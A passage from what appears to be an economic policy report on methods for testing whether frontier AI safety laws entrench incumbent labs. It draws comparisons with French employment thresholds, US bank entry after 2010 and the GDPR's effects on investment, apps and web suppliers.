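A researcher who knew these shares could divide the measured difference by 0.4 to find τ, but this would also multiply the effect of every other difference between the two countries by 2.5. If scarce European capital had lowered the number of new labs by two, the researcher would wrongly attribute a loss of five labs to the law.

Comparing companies within one country would avoid much of this. A researcher could test whether American developers that planned to sell more in Europe fared worse after August 2025. But frontier developers seldom publish their sales by region, and a startup that has not launched has no sales to report. Companies also choose where to sell, so a developer with a weak model might stay out of Europe for reasons unrelated to regulation.

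## Can legal thresholds and sudden changes in the law isolate the effect?

A legal threshold imposes different duties on companies that may be nearly identical. Two labs on opposite sides of the threshold can pay the same prices for chips and researchers and sell to the same customers. A sudden change in the law offers a similar comparison over time. Comparing countries works badly because developers in different places often face the same law.

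### What French employers do at 50 workers

French companies take on many extra duties when they reach 50 employees. They must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and create a profit-sharing plan. Dismissing ten or more people at once also becomes much more expensive. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of these duties from the number of companies of each size.

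Company sizes usually follow a power law, in which the number of companies with n employees is proportional to n^(−β). On a graph with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line. Using tax records for all French companies from 1995 to 2007, Garicano and colleagues found that the line breaks at 50 employees. Unusually many companies have between about 46 and 49 employees, and unusually few have 50 or slightly more. Beyond this dip, there are still fewer companies of every size than the line for smaller companies predicts. Microeconomic Insights' *Why small isn't always beautiful* points out that the line has no such break in the United States, where 50 employees did not trigger these duties.

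The bulge, or "bunching", consists of companies that would have grown a little larger without the law. An owner who could profitably employ 55 people stays at 49 if the duties would cost more than the extra profit. A one-off or fixed cost would produce only the bulge and the valley, so the shortage of much larger companies means the duties also make each worker more expensive, by an estimated 2.3%.

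Small companies benefited most. In the model, large companies hire fewer people because of the duties, wages fall, and more people start businesses. If wages can adjust freely, small companies' profits rise by about 7% and large companies' profits fall by more than 1%. A rule with a size threshold can therefore increase entry, but it can also discourage growth. ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank, describes a study of more than 150,000 French companies in which the threshold reduced innovation among those just below it.

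Small AI labs are unlikely to gain in the same way. They would do so only if the frontier laws reduced large developers' demand for researchers or chips enough to lower wages or chip prices, and the compliance costs are far too small for that.

### Do developers stop just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP?

A developer that wanted to avoid the EU's heavier duties could stop training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or at 9 × 10^25 FLOP to stay under the threshold in the American laws. A researcher would look for a cluster of models just below each threshold and a gap just above it.

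The researcher also needs to know what the distribution would look like without the law. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, found a pattern that could serve the same purpose as the French power law. Between 2017 and 2023, developers used roughly ten times as much compute in total on models that were ten times as large. This implies similar numbers of models in each tenfold range of training compute, so a shortage just above a threshold would be noticeable if there were enough models.

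There are currently too few models to test whether a legal threshold leads developers to stay below it. Only three were publicly known to be above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026. Suppose a researcher finds eight models within a factor of two of the threshold, and that without the law each would be equally likely to fall on either side. The chance of at most one being above is 9/256, or 3.5%, and the chance of at most two is 14%. At least seven of the eight would therefore have to be below the threshold to count as evidence at the usual 5% level. With 50 models, 32 below and 18 above would be enough. That split would occur if 25 models would have been above the threshold without the law, and the law moved seven of them below it.

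Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed each threshold:

| | April 2025 | End of 2028, median forecast | End of 2028, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

In the median forecasts, about 84 models fall between the two thresholds, or roughly 25 for every doubling of compute. Nearly 50 models could therefore be within a factor of two of 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, which is about the earliest a test would be useful.

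The date may well slip. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. The count was three in May 2026, so even the lowest scenario may have been too high, although public lists omit some models. The test would also fail if legislators kept raising the threshold along with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning expect only 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run.

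The forecast is too imprecise to serve as the counterfactual, so a shortfall from it can't simply be attributed to the law. Kumar and Manning warn that rules may make companies less willing to release covered models. But if the EU's rules prevented a quarter of the 165 models, about 124 would remain, which is well within the forecast range.

Measurement error is a worse problem than the number of models. When Garicano and colleagues drew the size distribution that their model predicts, the break at 50 was clear with a measurement error of 0.15, the standard deviation of the logarithm of company size. With an error of 0.5, it was almost invisible. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5 range from 40,000 chips for 90 days to 100,000 chips for 165 days, so the highest figure for its chip-days is 4.6 times the lowest. If that range has a 90% chance of containing the truth, the equivalent error is

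ln(4.6) ÷ 3.29 ≈ 0.46

Estimates this rough are too imprecise to distinguish a model at 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP from one at 1.1 × 10^26, and the test depends on that distinction.

Epoch AI had compute estimates for only 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023. The missing models may not be a random sample, since a developer close to a threshold has more reason than most to keep its compute secret. The EU's AI Office receives notifications from developers that cross 10^25 FLOP, but developers that stop just short don't have to notify it.

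Even a clear cluster of models below 10^26 FLOP would not prove that developers were avoiding the law. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, SB 53's first year, were below that threshold, but better training methods can explain this, and Anthropic counted as a large frontier developer anyway. Models designed to avoid the law should be just under the threshold, while efficient models could be anywhere below it. Telling them apart requires precise compute figures, which developers don't publish.

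### Would a company stop growing at $500 million?

Revenue is easier to measure than compute. Suppose that crossing $500 million costs a developer $3 million a year in extra compliance, and that it keeps 30% of any additional revenue as profit. It would gain by holding its revenue at $500 million only if that revenue would otherwise have been below

$500 million + $3 million ÷ 0.3 = $510 million

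A company that doubles its sales every year grows by 2% in about ten days. Revenue is counted over a whole calendar year, so a company like Heron, which goes from $300 million to $700 million, skips the range where halting growth would be worthwhile. A French workshop can stay at 49 employees for decades, but a successful AI lab is unlikely to turn away customers for a year to avoid an audit. It also can't avoid the threshold by splitting in two, because affiliates' revenue is included.

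If crossing the $500 million threshold also delays releases, and the total cost is $100 million a year, a developer would gain by staying below the threshold unless it expected more than $833 million in revenue. An absence of developers with revenue between $500 million and $800 million would therefore be a sign that the laws cost them much more than the paperwork does. But so few AI companies have revenue in that range that the gap would have to persist for years to count as evidence.

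The revenue threshold should deter new companies even less, because its cost is distant and uncertain. If it does harm, it will more likely slow a growing company than stop someone from founding one.

### How sudden were the legal changes?

An event is useful to a researcher if it surprised people and affected some developers much more than others. The candidate events differ a good deal in both respects.

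| Event | Most affected | Least affected | What one could measure | Surprise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's legislature passes SB 1047 (August 2024) and Newsom vetoes it (29 September 2024) | Developers planning very expensive models, whatever their revenue | Startups with cheaper models | Share prices, funding, moves out of California | Partly |
| Developers sign or reject the EU Code of Practice (July and August 2025) | Signatories | Developers that refused, such as Meta | European release dates, published evaluations | Partly |
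| Newsom signs SB 53 (29 September 2025) | Developers above $500 million in revenue | Smaller developers, models below 10^26 FLOP | Funding and release dates on each side of the line | Slight |
| Trump signs the order against state AI laws (11 December 2025) | All developers subject to state laws | Developers with no American business | Share prices, funding | Slight |
| Hochul signs RAISE after agreeing to narrow it (19 December 2025) | Well-funded labs with little revenue, which escaped the heavier duties | Large developers, which remained covered | Funding for new labs, plans for large training runs | Partly |
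| EU delays its high-risk rules (July 2026) | Companies selling products such as hiring software | Developers of general-purpose models | New products and funding in high-risk fields | Slight |

The SB 1047 veto is the best candidate for a surprise, because it followed what the law firm Linklaters called "weeks of uncertainty". The bill defined covered models by the cost of their computing power (Crowell & Moring, *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill*), so it would have applied to a rich startup with no revenue as well as to Google. Newsom announced the veto on a Sunday (CFO Dive), so Monday's share prices were the first that could reflect it. OpenAI had warned that the bill might drive companies out of California (Fortune, 2024), so a researcher could also check whether fewer AI companies moved or hired elsewhere after the veto.

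But some investors may have seen the veto coming. According to Georgetown University's CSET, observers thought lobbying by technology and venture capital firms was an important reason for it. Lobbyists often have a good idea of a governor's intentions. OpenAI also announced three days after the veto that it had raised $6.6 billion, which makes it hard to attribute that week's enthusiasm for AI companies to the veto.

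The signing of SB 53 was less of a surprise, since Newsom had helped shape the bill after vetoing its predecessor, SB 1047. Anthropic also released Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same day, which makes the effect of the signing harder to isolate. Because the signing mainly affected incumbents, it could be used to estimate what the law cost them, but not whether it hurt new labs.

The change to New York's bill is the most relevant to entrants, because well-funded labs without revenue no longer faced the heavier duties. If the earlier bill had been deterring investors, funding should have shifted towards new labs after December 2025. But Trump had signed his order against state laws eight days before Hochul signed RAISE, and the next quarter's record funding went mostly to incumbents for reasons specific to them. Hochul's negotiations with legislators also gave some people advance notice of the change.

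Trump's order is a poor natural experiment. A draft had leaked in November, and the order did not suspend any state law. It also reduced the expected burden on nearly every American developer at once, which leaves only foreign companies for comparison.

Comparing companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice with those that refused has a different flaw, because the companies chose whether to sign. A developer that expected to struggle with the code was more likely to refuse it, so a later difference in performance could reflect either the reasons for refusing or the effects of refusing. Meta, which refused, was also rebuilding its AI division that summer. Both groups had to obey the AI Act, so comparing them would measure the effect of one way of complying rather than the effect of the law itself.

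The EU's delay was no surprise either. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) argued in January that a delay would damage the EU's credibility without giving it the scale or capital to compete. The Council and the Parliament adopted their positions in March, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, four months before the delay became law. The delay is useful as a check because it left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged. If funding for European frontier labs rose as much after the delay as funding for hiring software did, something other than the delay was probably responsible.

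### What can share prices reveal?

Event studies work best when many similar companies have share prices. OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held during all these events, as were the new labs that regulation is supposed to keep out. A private company's valuation changes when it raises money, perhaps twice a year, so nobody can measure its change over two days in September 2024.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta do have daily share prices, but they are so large that a safety law hardly affects their value. Suppose a developer is worth $2 trillion and its shares typically move 1.5% a day for reasons unrelated to the wider market. Over two days, they typically move 1.5% × √2, or about 2.1%. A reaction to the law has to be roughly twice that to be statistically significant, or about 4% ($83 billion). Averaging over several companies helps less than usual, because the same AI news moves all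 their shares.

Prices also show only the part of an effect that investors did not expect. If they thought a veto had probability p, and the veto is worth V to the company, its value changes by

(1 − p) × V

If SB 1047 would have cost a company $10 billion and investors thought a veto was 60% likely, the veto would raise the company's value by $4 billion. For a company worth about $2 trillion, that is a rise of 0.2%, which is far too small to notice.

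The direction of the change in an incumbent's share price is also ambiguous. A law that entrenches an incumbent imposes a cost on it but also protects it from competitors. If the cost and the protection are each worth $1 billion, the share price will not move, even though the law keeps rivals out. Only the entrants' share prices could resolve this, but entrants are not publicly traded.

No event study of the SB 1047 veto seems to have been published. The closest study is *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (International Monetary Fund, 2026), which looks at share prices around the European Commission's proposal of the AI Act in April 2021. Companies that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster hiring of AI staff had higher returns after the announcement. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI and for companies with earlier compliance experience, and neither company size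 nor lobbying explained it. The study concludes that investors valued experience with European regulation.

This is some of the better evidence for entrenchment, because new companies lack the experience that established ones have. It also fits the relative fall in European AI startups that the Milan thesis found after the same announcement. But the advantage belonged to companies established in Europe, not to the largest ones, and the study compares listed companies with one another. It also provides little evidence of how investors view frontier rules, because the 2021 proposal contained none.

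Future studies may do better because Anthropic's planned share sale would create a daily share price for a company that depends almost entirely on frontier AI. News coverage could also help researchers choose which dates to study. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) analysed 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk and linked peaks in coverage mainly to policy developments, including the AI Act, executive orders and state laws.

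### When companies act before the deadline

Anticipation effects make it hard to find a normal period to compare with the law's first years. Suppose founders start ten labs in a normal year. Legislators then introduce a bill, investors become cautious, and founders start only eight labs the next year. When the law takes effect, the number falls to six. A researcher who uses the year before the law took effect as the baseline finds a loss of two labs, but the real loss is four.

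Financial markets can react earlier still. *Weapons and wealth* (Comincioli, Donadelli and Rizzati, 2025) studies the EU's Readiness 2030 defence plan and finds that defence companies' shares rose strongly, especially before the announcement. A study that began on the day of the announcement would have missed much of the effect.

Developers' anticipation of a law can also make it look more harmful than it is. The EU gave models already on the market by 2 August 2025 extra time to comply, so developers had a reason to release a model in July instead of August. If they normally release ten models a month and bring three forward, there will be 13 in July and seven in August. Comparing the two months shows a fall of six, even though the total over both months is unchanged.

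One remedy is to use a baseline period from before anyone expected the law. For California, that means the time before SB 1047 appeared in early 2024, which includes little more than a year after ChatGPT's release. For the AI Act, it means the time before April 2021, when hardly any of today's frontier labs existed.

Illinois offers a clearer starting point. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the state Senate took no action on the bill from April 2025 until May 2026. A senator filed the first amendment on 11 May, the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later. Most of the news about the bill therefore came within about two weeks. After those votes, Governor Pritzker's signature in July can't have surprised many people.

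### A test that could start in 2028

The Illinois audit requirement is the best opportunity to plan a test before the data exist. It applies to each company from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later, and neither California nor New York has an equivalent (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The number of new labs would be a poor outcome to study because so few serious ones start each year. It would be better to test whether the audit slows companies that have recently become large more than it slows long-established ones. The main outcome could be the number of months between a developer's major releases, which outsiders can observe and which would rise if the audit caused a substantial delay.

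| Group | Audit duty | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Recent arrivals, with a model above 10^26 FLOP and revenue that first passed $500 million in 2025 or 2026 | From January 2028 | The companies that the audit might hold back |
| Established developers that passed both thresholds earlier | From January 2028 | To show whether incumbents bear the audit more easily |
| AI developers with similar revenue whose largest model is below 3 × 10^25 FLOP | None | To show what would have happened without the audit |
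| AI companies that build only on other developers' models | None | To detect trends that have nothing to do with the audit |

The choice of years matters because a company that passes $500 million also takes on the heavier duties in California and New York. Companies that passed it in 2025 or 2026 will already have those duties by January 2027. For them, the audit will be the main change in January 2028, since Illinois's framework requirement largely repeats California's. A company that first passes $500 million in 2028 will take on all the duties within about three months, so a researcher could not separate their effects.

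The third group's limit of 3 × 10^25 FLOP leaves room for errors in estimating compute. The fourth group follows the example of *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026), which studied data-centre openings in 158 countries. Cryptocurrency data centres, which privacy laws on data transfers don't affect, showed no response to those laws. This strengthens the evidence that the laws caused the changes found among other data centres.

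Much of the data will be public. The Illinois General Assembly's bill requires the state to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, which they must start filing in January 2027. Under the bill's final text, each audit report must name the people involved, describe the auditor's methods and explain any important departures from the requirements. Developers don't have to disclose what they paid for an auditor or how long they waited for one. Researchers should start asking for this information in 2027, because the law could plausibly favour incumbents if auditors served their biggest clients first.

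The release data should go back to the beginning of 2025, so that researchers can treat the period from May 2026 to December 2027 separately, as a time when developers may already have been preparing. If the change in the average release interval typically varies by 1.5 months between companies, the smallest delay that a test with n companies in each group would detect 80% of the time is about

2.8 × 1.5 × √(2 ÷ n) months

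This is 2.1 months with eight companies in each group and 1.3 months with twenty. The test would miss a two-week delay but would probably detect one long enough to threaten a young lab. There may be fewer than eight recent arrivals by 2028, in which case the researcher would have to add later ones and accept a less precise answer.

Researchers should announce in advance which results would count against each side. If the recent arrivals' release intervals grow by at least two months more than those of similar companies without the duty, while established developers' intervals barely change, that would count against the claim that the audit is harmless to competition. If the whole margin of error for the recent arrivals lies below two months, and they find auditors as quickly and cheaply as the incumbents do, that would count against the audit's critics. If everyone slows down equally, the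 audit is a burden but gives incumbents no special advantage. A margin of error that includes both zero and two months would settle nothing.

A second measure is whether each covered model becomes available in Illinois on the same day as in neighbouring Indiana. Compute, capital and talent would be almost identical for the two releases, so a delay in Illinois alone would almost certainly be due to Illinois law. Researchers could also look at whether companies stay in the state. A company with $700 million in revenue, 3% of it from Illinois, and a 30% profit on those sales would lose about $6 million a year by leaving. Staying would suggest that the state's rules cost it less than that, much as French companies' sizes revealed the cost of the duties that begin at 50 employees. This reasoning works only if leaving Illinois would end the audit duty. The section on audits doesn't mention where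 a developer operates, so the courts may have to decide whether it would.

Later changes in the law could make this plan unworkable. A developer may satisfy the Illinois requirements by following a federal law with equivalent audits, if the state approves it as a substitute. If Congress introduced such audits nationwide in 2028, researchers could no longer study the Illinois duty as a separate change. A court order suspending the Illinois audit on procedural grounds would be more helpful, especially if it came unexpectedly after developers had hired auditors. Researchers could then see whether recent entrants sped up after the suspension.

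## How have researchers separated regulation from other barriers in other industries?

Strict new rules in banking and data protection also coincided with other shocks, and researchers have had years of data to separate the effects of the two. Their methods range from modelling each founder's decision to scanning thousands of websites in the week a law took effect.

### Why did Americans stop founding banks?

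Americans founded more than 130 banks a year on average from 1976 to 2009, but only four in total from 2010 to 2015. Either tighter regulation or economic conditions could explain the drop. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, made new banks keep to their approved business plans for seven years instead of three. But the economy was also weak, and interest rates had fallen almost to zero.

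Low interest rates are especially hard on new banks, which have no older loans still earning higher interest. Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, found a correlation of 0.92 between new banks' interest margins and the federal funds rate, the main short-term interest rate. The correlation was 0.27 for large established banks.

Adams and Gramlich, both at the Federal Reserve, modelled the decision to open a bank in each of about 3,100 counties in each year. In their model, a founder enters if

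local demand + interest rate + borrowers' risk + regulation + chance > 0

Local demand covers things like population and income. Regulation is a set of switches, one for each major law, that turn on when the law arrives and stay on. The last switch turns on in 2010. Once the model had learned from the data how much each term mattered, Adams and Gramlich could turn that switch off and see how many banks it predicted. These are the results from the version that starts in 1999:

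| Predicted new banks a year | Economy of 2006 | Economy of 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the post-2010 switch | 136 | 34 |
| With the post-2010 switch | 9 | Almost none |

The economy alone would have cut the number from the predicted 2006 level of 136 to 34, a 75% drop. The switch alone would have cut it by 94%. The two percentages add up to far more than 100% because either cause could have stopped the same founder, just as a safety test and a high chip price might each stop the same lab.

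The 75% is the more reliable figure because it comes from factors Adams and Gramlich could measure. The switch captures everything else that changed around 2010 and lasted, including greater fear of risk after the crisis. They therefore conclude that regulation alone could have caused between 0% and 93% of the fall.

Most of their other versions put the economy's share between 61% and 86%, and two that used only data up to 2009 gave 74% and 75%. But the result depends on how the model treats interest rates. The main versions use the logarithm of the rate, so a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% matters as much as a fall from 10% to 5%. When Adams and Gramlich assumed that each percentage point matters equally, the economy's share dropped to 52% in the data from 1999 and 31% in that from 1976. Rates had not gone below about 1.1% before the crisis, so pre-crisis data could not show which assumption was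 right.

Interest rates have since risen again, and the Federal Reserve's main rate passed 5% in 2023, yet founders opened only nine banks that year. Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026), in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, used data from 1960 to 2023 and found that technology mattered most. Online banking lets an established bank serve distant customers without a branch, so fewer places have room for a new one. Under 2023 conditions, their model predicts that a large cut in both regulation and opening capital would add 13 banks a year, although their conclusion says five or six. Either number is far below the average of 185 new banks a year between 1960 and 2006.

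The case for technology as the main obstacle is weaker than it looks. Jones and colleagues had only 64 yearly observations to separate the effects of eight factors. They measured regulation by the number of pages in the Federal Register, which covers rules for the whole economy. The post-crisis rules also mostly stayed in force while interest rates rose, so we would expect no recovery if regulation had been the main obstacle.

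The banking method would be hard to use for frontier AI. Adams and Gramlich had data from thousands of counties with different local conditions, over decades in which interest rates rose and fell. Frontier AI has three years of entries before California's law took effect. Most costs rose during those years, and labs everywhere buy chips in much the same market. Researchers could not use a model fitted to those three years to estimate how many labs would have started at 2026 prices without the law.

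Banks also need permission to open. The median state's application fee was only $3,000, compared with a legal minimum of $1.5 million in opening capital. If regulation stopped founders, it probably did so through approval, capital requirements and supervision rather than the fee. California's SB 53 requires none of these from a new lab.

### How did Europe's privacy law affect investors?

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and began to apply it on 25 May 2018. Like the AI Act, it covers companies outside Europe that serve people in the EU. It took effect for thousands of companies on the same day but affected some much more than others, because a company that sells targeted advertising handles far more personal data than one that makes furniture. These features made its effects easier to measure than those of the bank rules.

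NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarises a study of 97,717 venture deals in Europe and the United States between 2014 and 2019. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, the monthly number of European deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to American deals, and the amount invested fell by 13%. Deals by European investors showed no statistically significant fall. Companies raising money for the first time lost more than those that had raised it before. The drop in American investment became smaller over time.

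This comparison of Europe with America has the same weakness as the Milan thesis on AI startups. A later version of the study, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, uses a triple-difference design, which also compares industries that rely heavily on data with industries that don't. A made-up example shows how the method works:

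| Funding rounds a month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| European data companies | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Other European companies | 100 | 105 | +5 |
| American data companies | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| Other American companies | 100 | 120 | +20 |

Comparing only the data companies suggests that Europe lost 40 rounds. But other European companies also did worse than their American counterparts, so part of that gap has nothing to do with privacy law. The triple difference is

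(−10 − 5) − (30 − 20) = −25

The first bracket removes whatever affected European companies in general, and the second removes whatever affected data companies in both places. Only a shock specific to European data companies could still bias the estimate.

Using this method, Jin and colleagues found a 19.2% relative decline in funding rounds that involved American investors without European partners. Americans also led fewer rounds. This matters for frontier AI because European labs depend on foreign investors for their largest rounds, and losing a lead investor can end a round even if others are willing to join. But investors may accept more regulation to get a stake in a frontier developer, because they have far fewer of these to choose from than small data companies.

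An earlier study, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, found much smaller effects on investment after the EU adopted the law in 2016 than after it began to apply in 2018. If investors in AI behave the same way, a study that measures only the response to the EU's political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023 could miss most of the Act's effect.

### Did privacy law remove a third of all apps?

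The largest estimate of entry and exit effects comes from phone apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter before the GDPR, rising to 600,000 around the time the law took effect. About a third of all apps left the store, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

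The study by Janßen and colleagues has no unaffected group for comparison. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared. The share ranged from 37.7% to 50% in six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Russia. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the law affected developers everywhere, but a worldwide cause unrelated to the GDPR could also have produced these results.

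Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, think Google's own app removals, rather than the GDPR, explain the drop in apps on Google Play. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps must work with recent versions of Android, and in 2018 it was removing old, copied and low-quality apps. The store lost 116,654 apps in one day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple, which had always cleared out old apps, lost only a small share of its apps in the months after the law took effect.

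Janßen and colleagues have evidence suggesting that the law caused apps to disappear. Within a quarter, 29.7% of apps that asked for sensitive data disappeared, compared with 15.6% of those that did not. But Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy, which could have produced a similar pattern. Kollnig and Binns conclude that nobody can separate the two causes without more data from Google.

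The fall in new apps is better evidence of the law's effect than the exits are, because entry also fell by about half on Apple's store, where Google's clean-up had no effect. A maturing market could still explain part of the fall. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law evidently prevented some entry, but the survey isn't enough to conclude that it caused the whole fall.

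Entering frontier AI costs far more than entering the app market. Google charged developers a one-time fee of $25, and one person can build a simple app, so a few hours of legal advice could cost more than the app would ever earn. Even the higher estimates of AI compliance costs are only a few percent of the cost of a large training run. A rule that halved the number of new apps might therefore stop very few frontier labs.

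One finding about apps may carry over to AI labs, though. The number of users of new apps fell by 45.3% relative to the size of the market, almost as much as the number of new apps. If the law had stopped only apps that nobody wanted, usage would have fallen much less. Developers apparently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed. If investors are equally bad at picking AI labs, a rule that stops labs from entering will stop some that would have succeeded.

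### Did the biggest suppliers stay ahead?

Entrenchment has to last, so researchers must keep measuring after the first shock. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) did this in *Privacy & market concentration* for the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. They scanned more than 27,000 websites just before the GDPR took effect and 13 more times by December 2018, using a connection that made them appear to be visiting from France.

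One week after the law took effect, the average website had cut its suppliers by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, notably Google and Facebook, so the market became 17% more concentrated. By the end of 2018, both changes had disappeared overall. Advertising, which regulators watched most closely, was the only category where websites still used fewer suppliers than before, and it was still 6.3% more concentrated.

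Johnson and colleagues could not find a valid control group either, since websites outside Europe also changed how they treated European visitors. They rely instead on how quickly websites changed. Very little besides the law could have changed thousands of websites in a week, so their first estimate is the most convincing. The recovery is harder to interpret because the use of such suppliers had been growing for years. Websites may also have decided that they could safely ignore the law, since regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020.

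After one week, there was strong evidence that the GDPR protected incumbents, but from December on, that evidence appeared only in advertising. Similarly, if developers rush to hire a few well-known auditors for the Illinois audits in early 2028, the rule may look more harmful to newcomers in the first months than it turns out to be.

The large suppliers may have gained because customers thought they were more likely to comply and so less of a legal risk. A bank could choose an established AI developer over a new one for the same reason, even if the new developer had no compliance costs. Estimates of compliance costs leave out this effect. To measure it, a researcher would need to know which models companies use and when they switch, and most companies keep this private.

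### Do small technology companies lose more?

*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), a working paper by Oxford researchers, is often cited for the claim that the GDPR hurt small companies most. It covered 61 countries and found that companies targeting the EU lost 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales, according to Citigroup, which helped fund the research. Large technology companies had no statistically significant loss. Small technology companies (those with fewer than 500 employees) lost about twice as much profit as the average company, according to VoxEU's *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally*.

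The published version, Frey and Presidente's *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (2024), has much smaller numbers. It covers 276,638 companies in 31 countries and leaves out those based in the EU. Technology companies' profits fell by 2.1%, their sales did not change, and the loss faded after about a year. Smaller companies still bore most of the burden. Frey and Presidente write that they do not necessarily interpret the relationship as causal.

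Because the GDPR applies wherever a company is based, they measured each company's exposure to it as

share of its industry's consumer sales that went to the EU in 2010 × (0 before 2018, 1 from 2018)

If the GDPR reduced profits, they should have fallen most in the industries that sold most to Europeans. The sales shares date from 2010, so companies could not have changed them in response to the law. Frey and Presidente also checked mining companies and non-digital manufacturers, which the GDPR should hardly affect, and found no effect.

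The study's weakness is that it assigns every software company in a country the same exposure, whether or not the company has European customers. The database also overrepresents large, old companies, and a company may disappear from it without going out of business. The study can therefore measure how much profit established companies lost, but not how many startups were never founded. Lost profit would be of little use for studying AI entrants, because a frontier lab with no revenue has no profit to lose.

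### Rules that left entry alone or raised it

All these cases involve laws suspected of keeping companies out, so they could give a one-sided picture. The bank data also cover laws that had no such effect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 imposed stricter financial reporting, but Adams and Gramlich found no significant change in the number of new banks afterwards in their main models. This did not surprise them, because the law mainly concerned publicly traded companies, which are usually much larger than new banks.

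Sarbanes-Oxley is a useful comparison for SB 53 because both laws place their heavier duties on companies larger than most entrants. The Sarbanes-Oxley experience suggests that a strict rule can leave entry unaffected if it exempts newcomers. The comparison is imperfect because a small bank can stay small and privately owned for decades, while a frontier lab must grow quickly to pay for its next model.

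Other banking laws were followed by more entry. The Riegle-Neal Act allowed banks to operate across state lines, which helped incumbents expand and led to many mergers, but Adams and Gramlich found that more new banks opened once it was in force. The Garn-St Germain Act of 1982 and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which let banks or savings institutions do more kinds of business, had smaller positive effects on entry. The estimate for each law also includes the effect of anything else that changed in the same year and lasted, so the economic recovery of the mid-1990s may explain part of the Riegle-Neal result.

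These laws removed restrictions, so they support the view that restrictions can keep companies out. A government can also help newcomers without loosening safety standards. From 1997, for example, small banks with few shareholders could avoid paying tax on their profits twice, and Jones and colleagues found that this was associated with significantly more new banks. California's planned CalCompute cluster might help new AI companies in a similar way.

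Rules can also create a market for new companies. Johnson and colleagues found that websites' use of privacy-compliance suppliers more than doubled after the GDPR. The Illinois audits should likewise create work for AI auditors. Those auditors would not compete with OpenAI or Anthropic, so a count of new "AI companies" might rise while the number of frontier entrants fell.

### Which method would work for frontier AI?

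The table compares the cases with frontier AI under the American state laws.

| Case | What researchers could observe | Exemption for small companies | Compliance cost beside the cost of entry | Length of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New American banks | About 3,100 counties a year | None for new banks, which had extra duties | Tiny application fee; cost of approval and supervision unknown | 38 years |
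| Venture deals and the GDPR | 97,717 deals | No general exemption | Unknown | 6 years |
| Apps and the GDPR | 4.1 million apps | No general exemption | Often high | About 3 years |
| Website suppliers and the GDPR | More than 27,000 websites | No general exemption | Unknown | 7 months |
| Company profits and the GDPR | 276,638 companies | No general exemption | Unknown | 10 years |
| Frontier AI and the state laws | 11 serious entrants since 2023 | Yes, from the heavier duties | At most about 2% of the final training run | 11 months |

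The GDPR is a closer parallel to the AI Act than to SB 53, because neither European law generally exempts young companies. Its results are therefore not a sound basis for predicting how the American laws will affect a startup like Heron, which escapes their main duties. The study of French employers is closer to the American laws in that respect, but it needed far more companies than frontier AI has.

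The triple difference transfers best, with funding rounds as the outcome. Funding rounds have dates, and there are more of them than labs because one startup can raise money several times. A researcher could compare startups that train general-purpose models with startups that build on other companies' models, in Europe and the United States, before and after the AI Act's duties began in August 2025. A boom in AI funding would affect both kinds of startup, and a shortage of European capital would affect both kinds in Europe.

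The number of rounds would still be a problem. If rounds are independent of one another and the startups that build on other companies' models have plenty of them, the smallest fall that the study would detect 80% of the time is about

1 − e^(−2.8 × √(4 ÷ n))

where n is the number of rounds by model developers in each region and period. With 20 rounds in each, the law would have to cut funding rounds by 71% before the study could reliably detect it. With 100, it would have to cut them by 43%. Detecting a fall of 19%, like the one after the GDPR, would take about 700 rounds in each group. No researcher will find that many among companies trying to reach the frontier.

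A study that included every startup training a model above 10^23 FLOP, where the AI Act's lighter duties begin, would cover many more funding rounds. But it would mostly measure the effect of those lighter duties, so a researcher should report the few companies near 10^25 FLOP separately.

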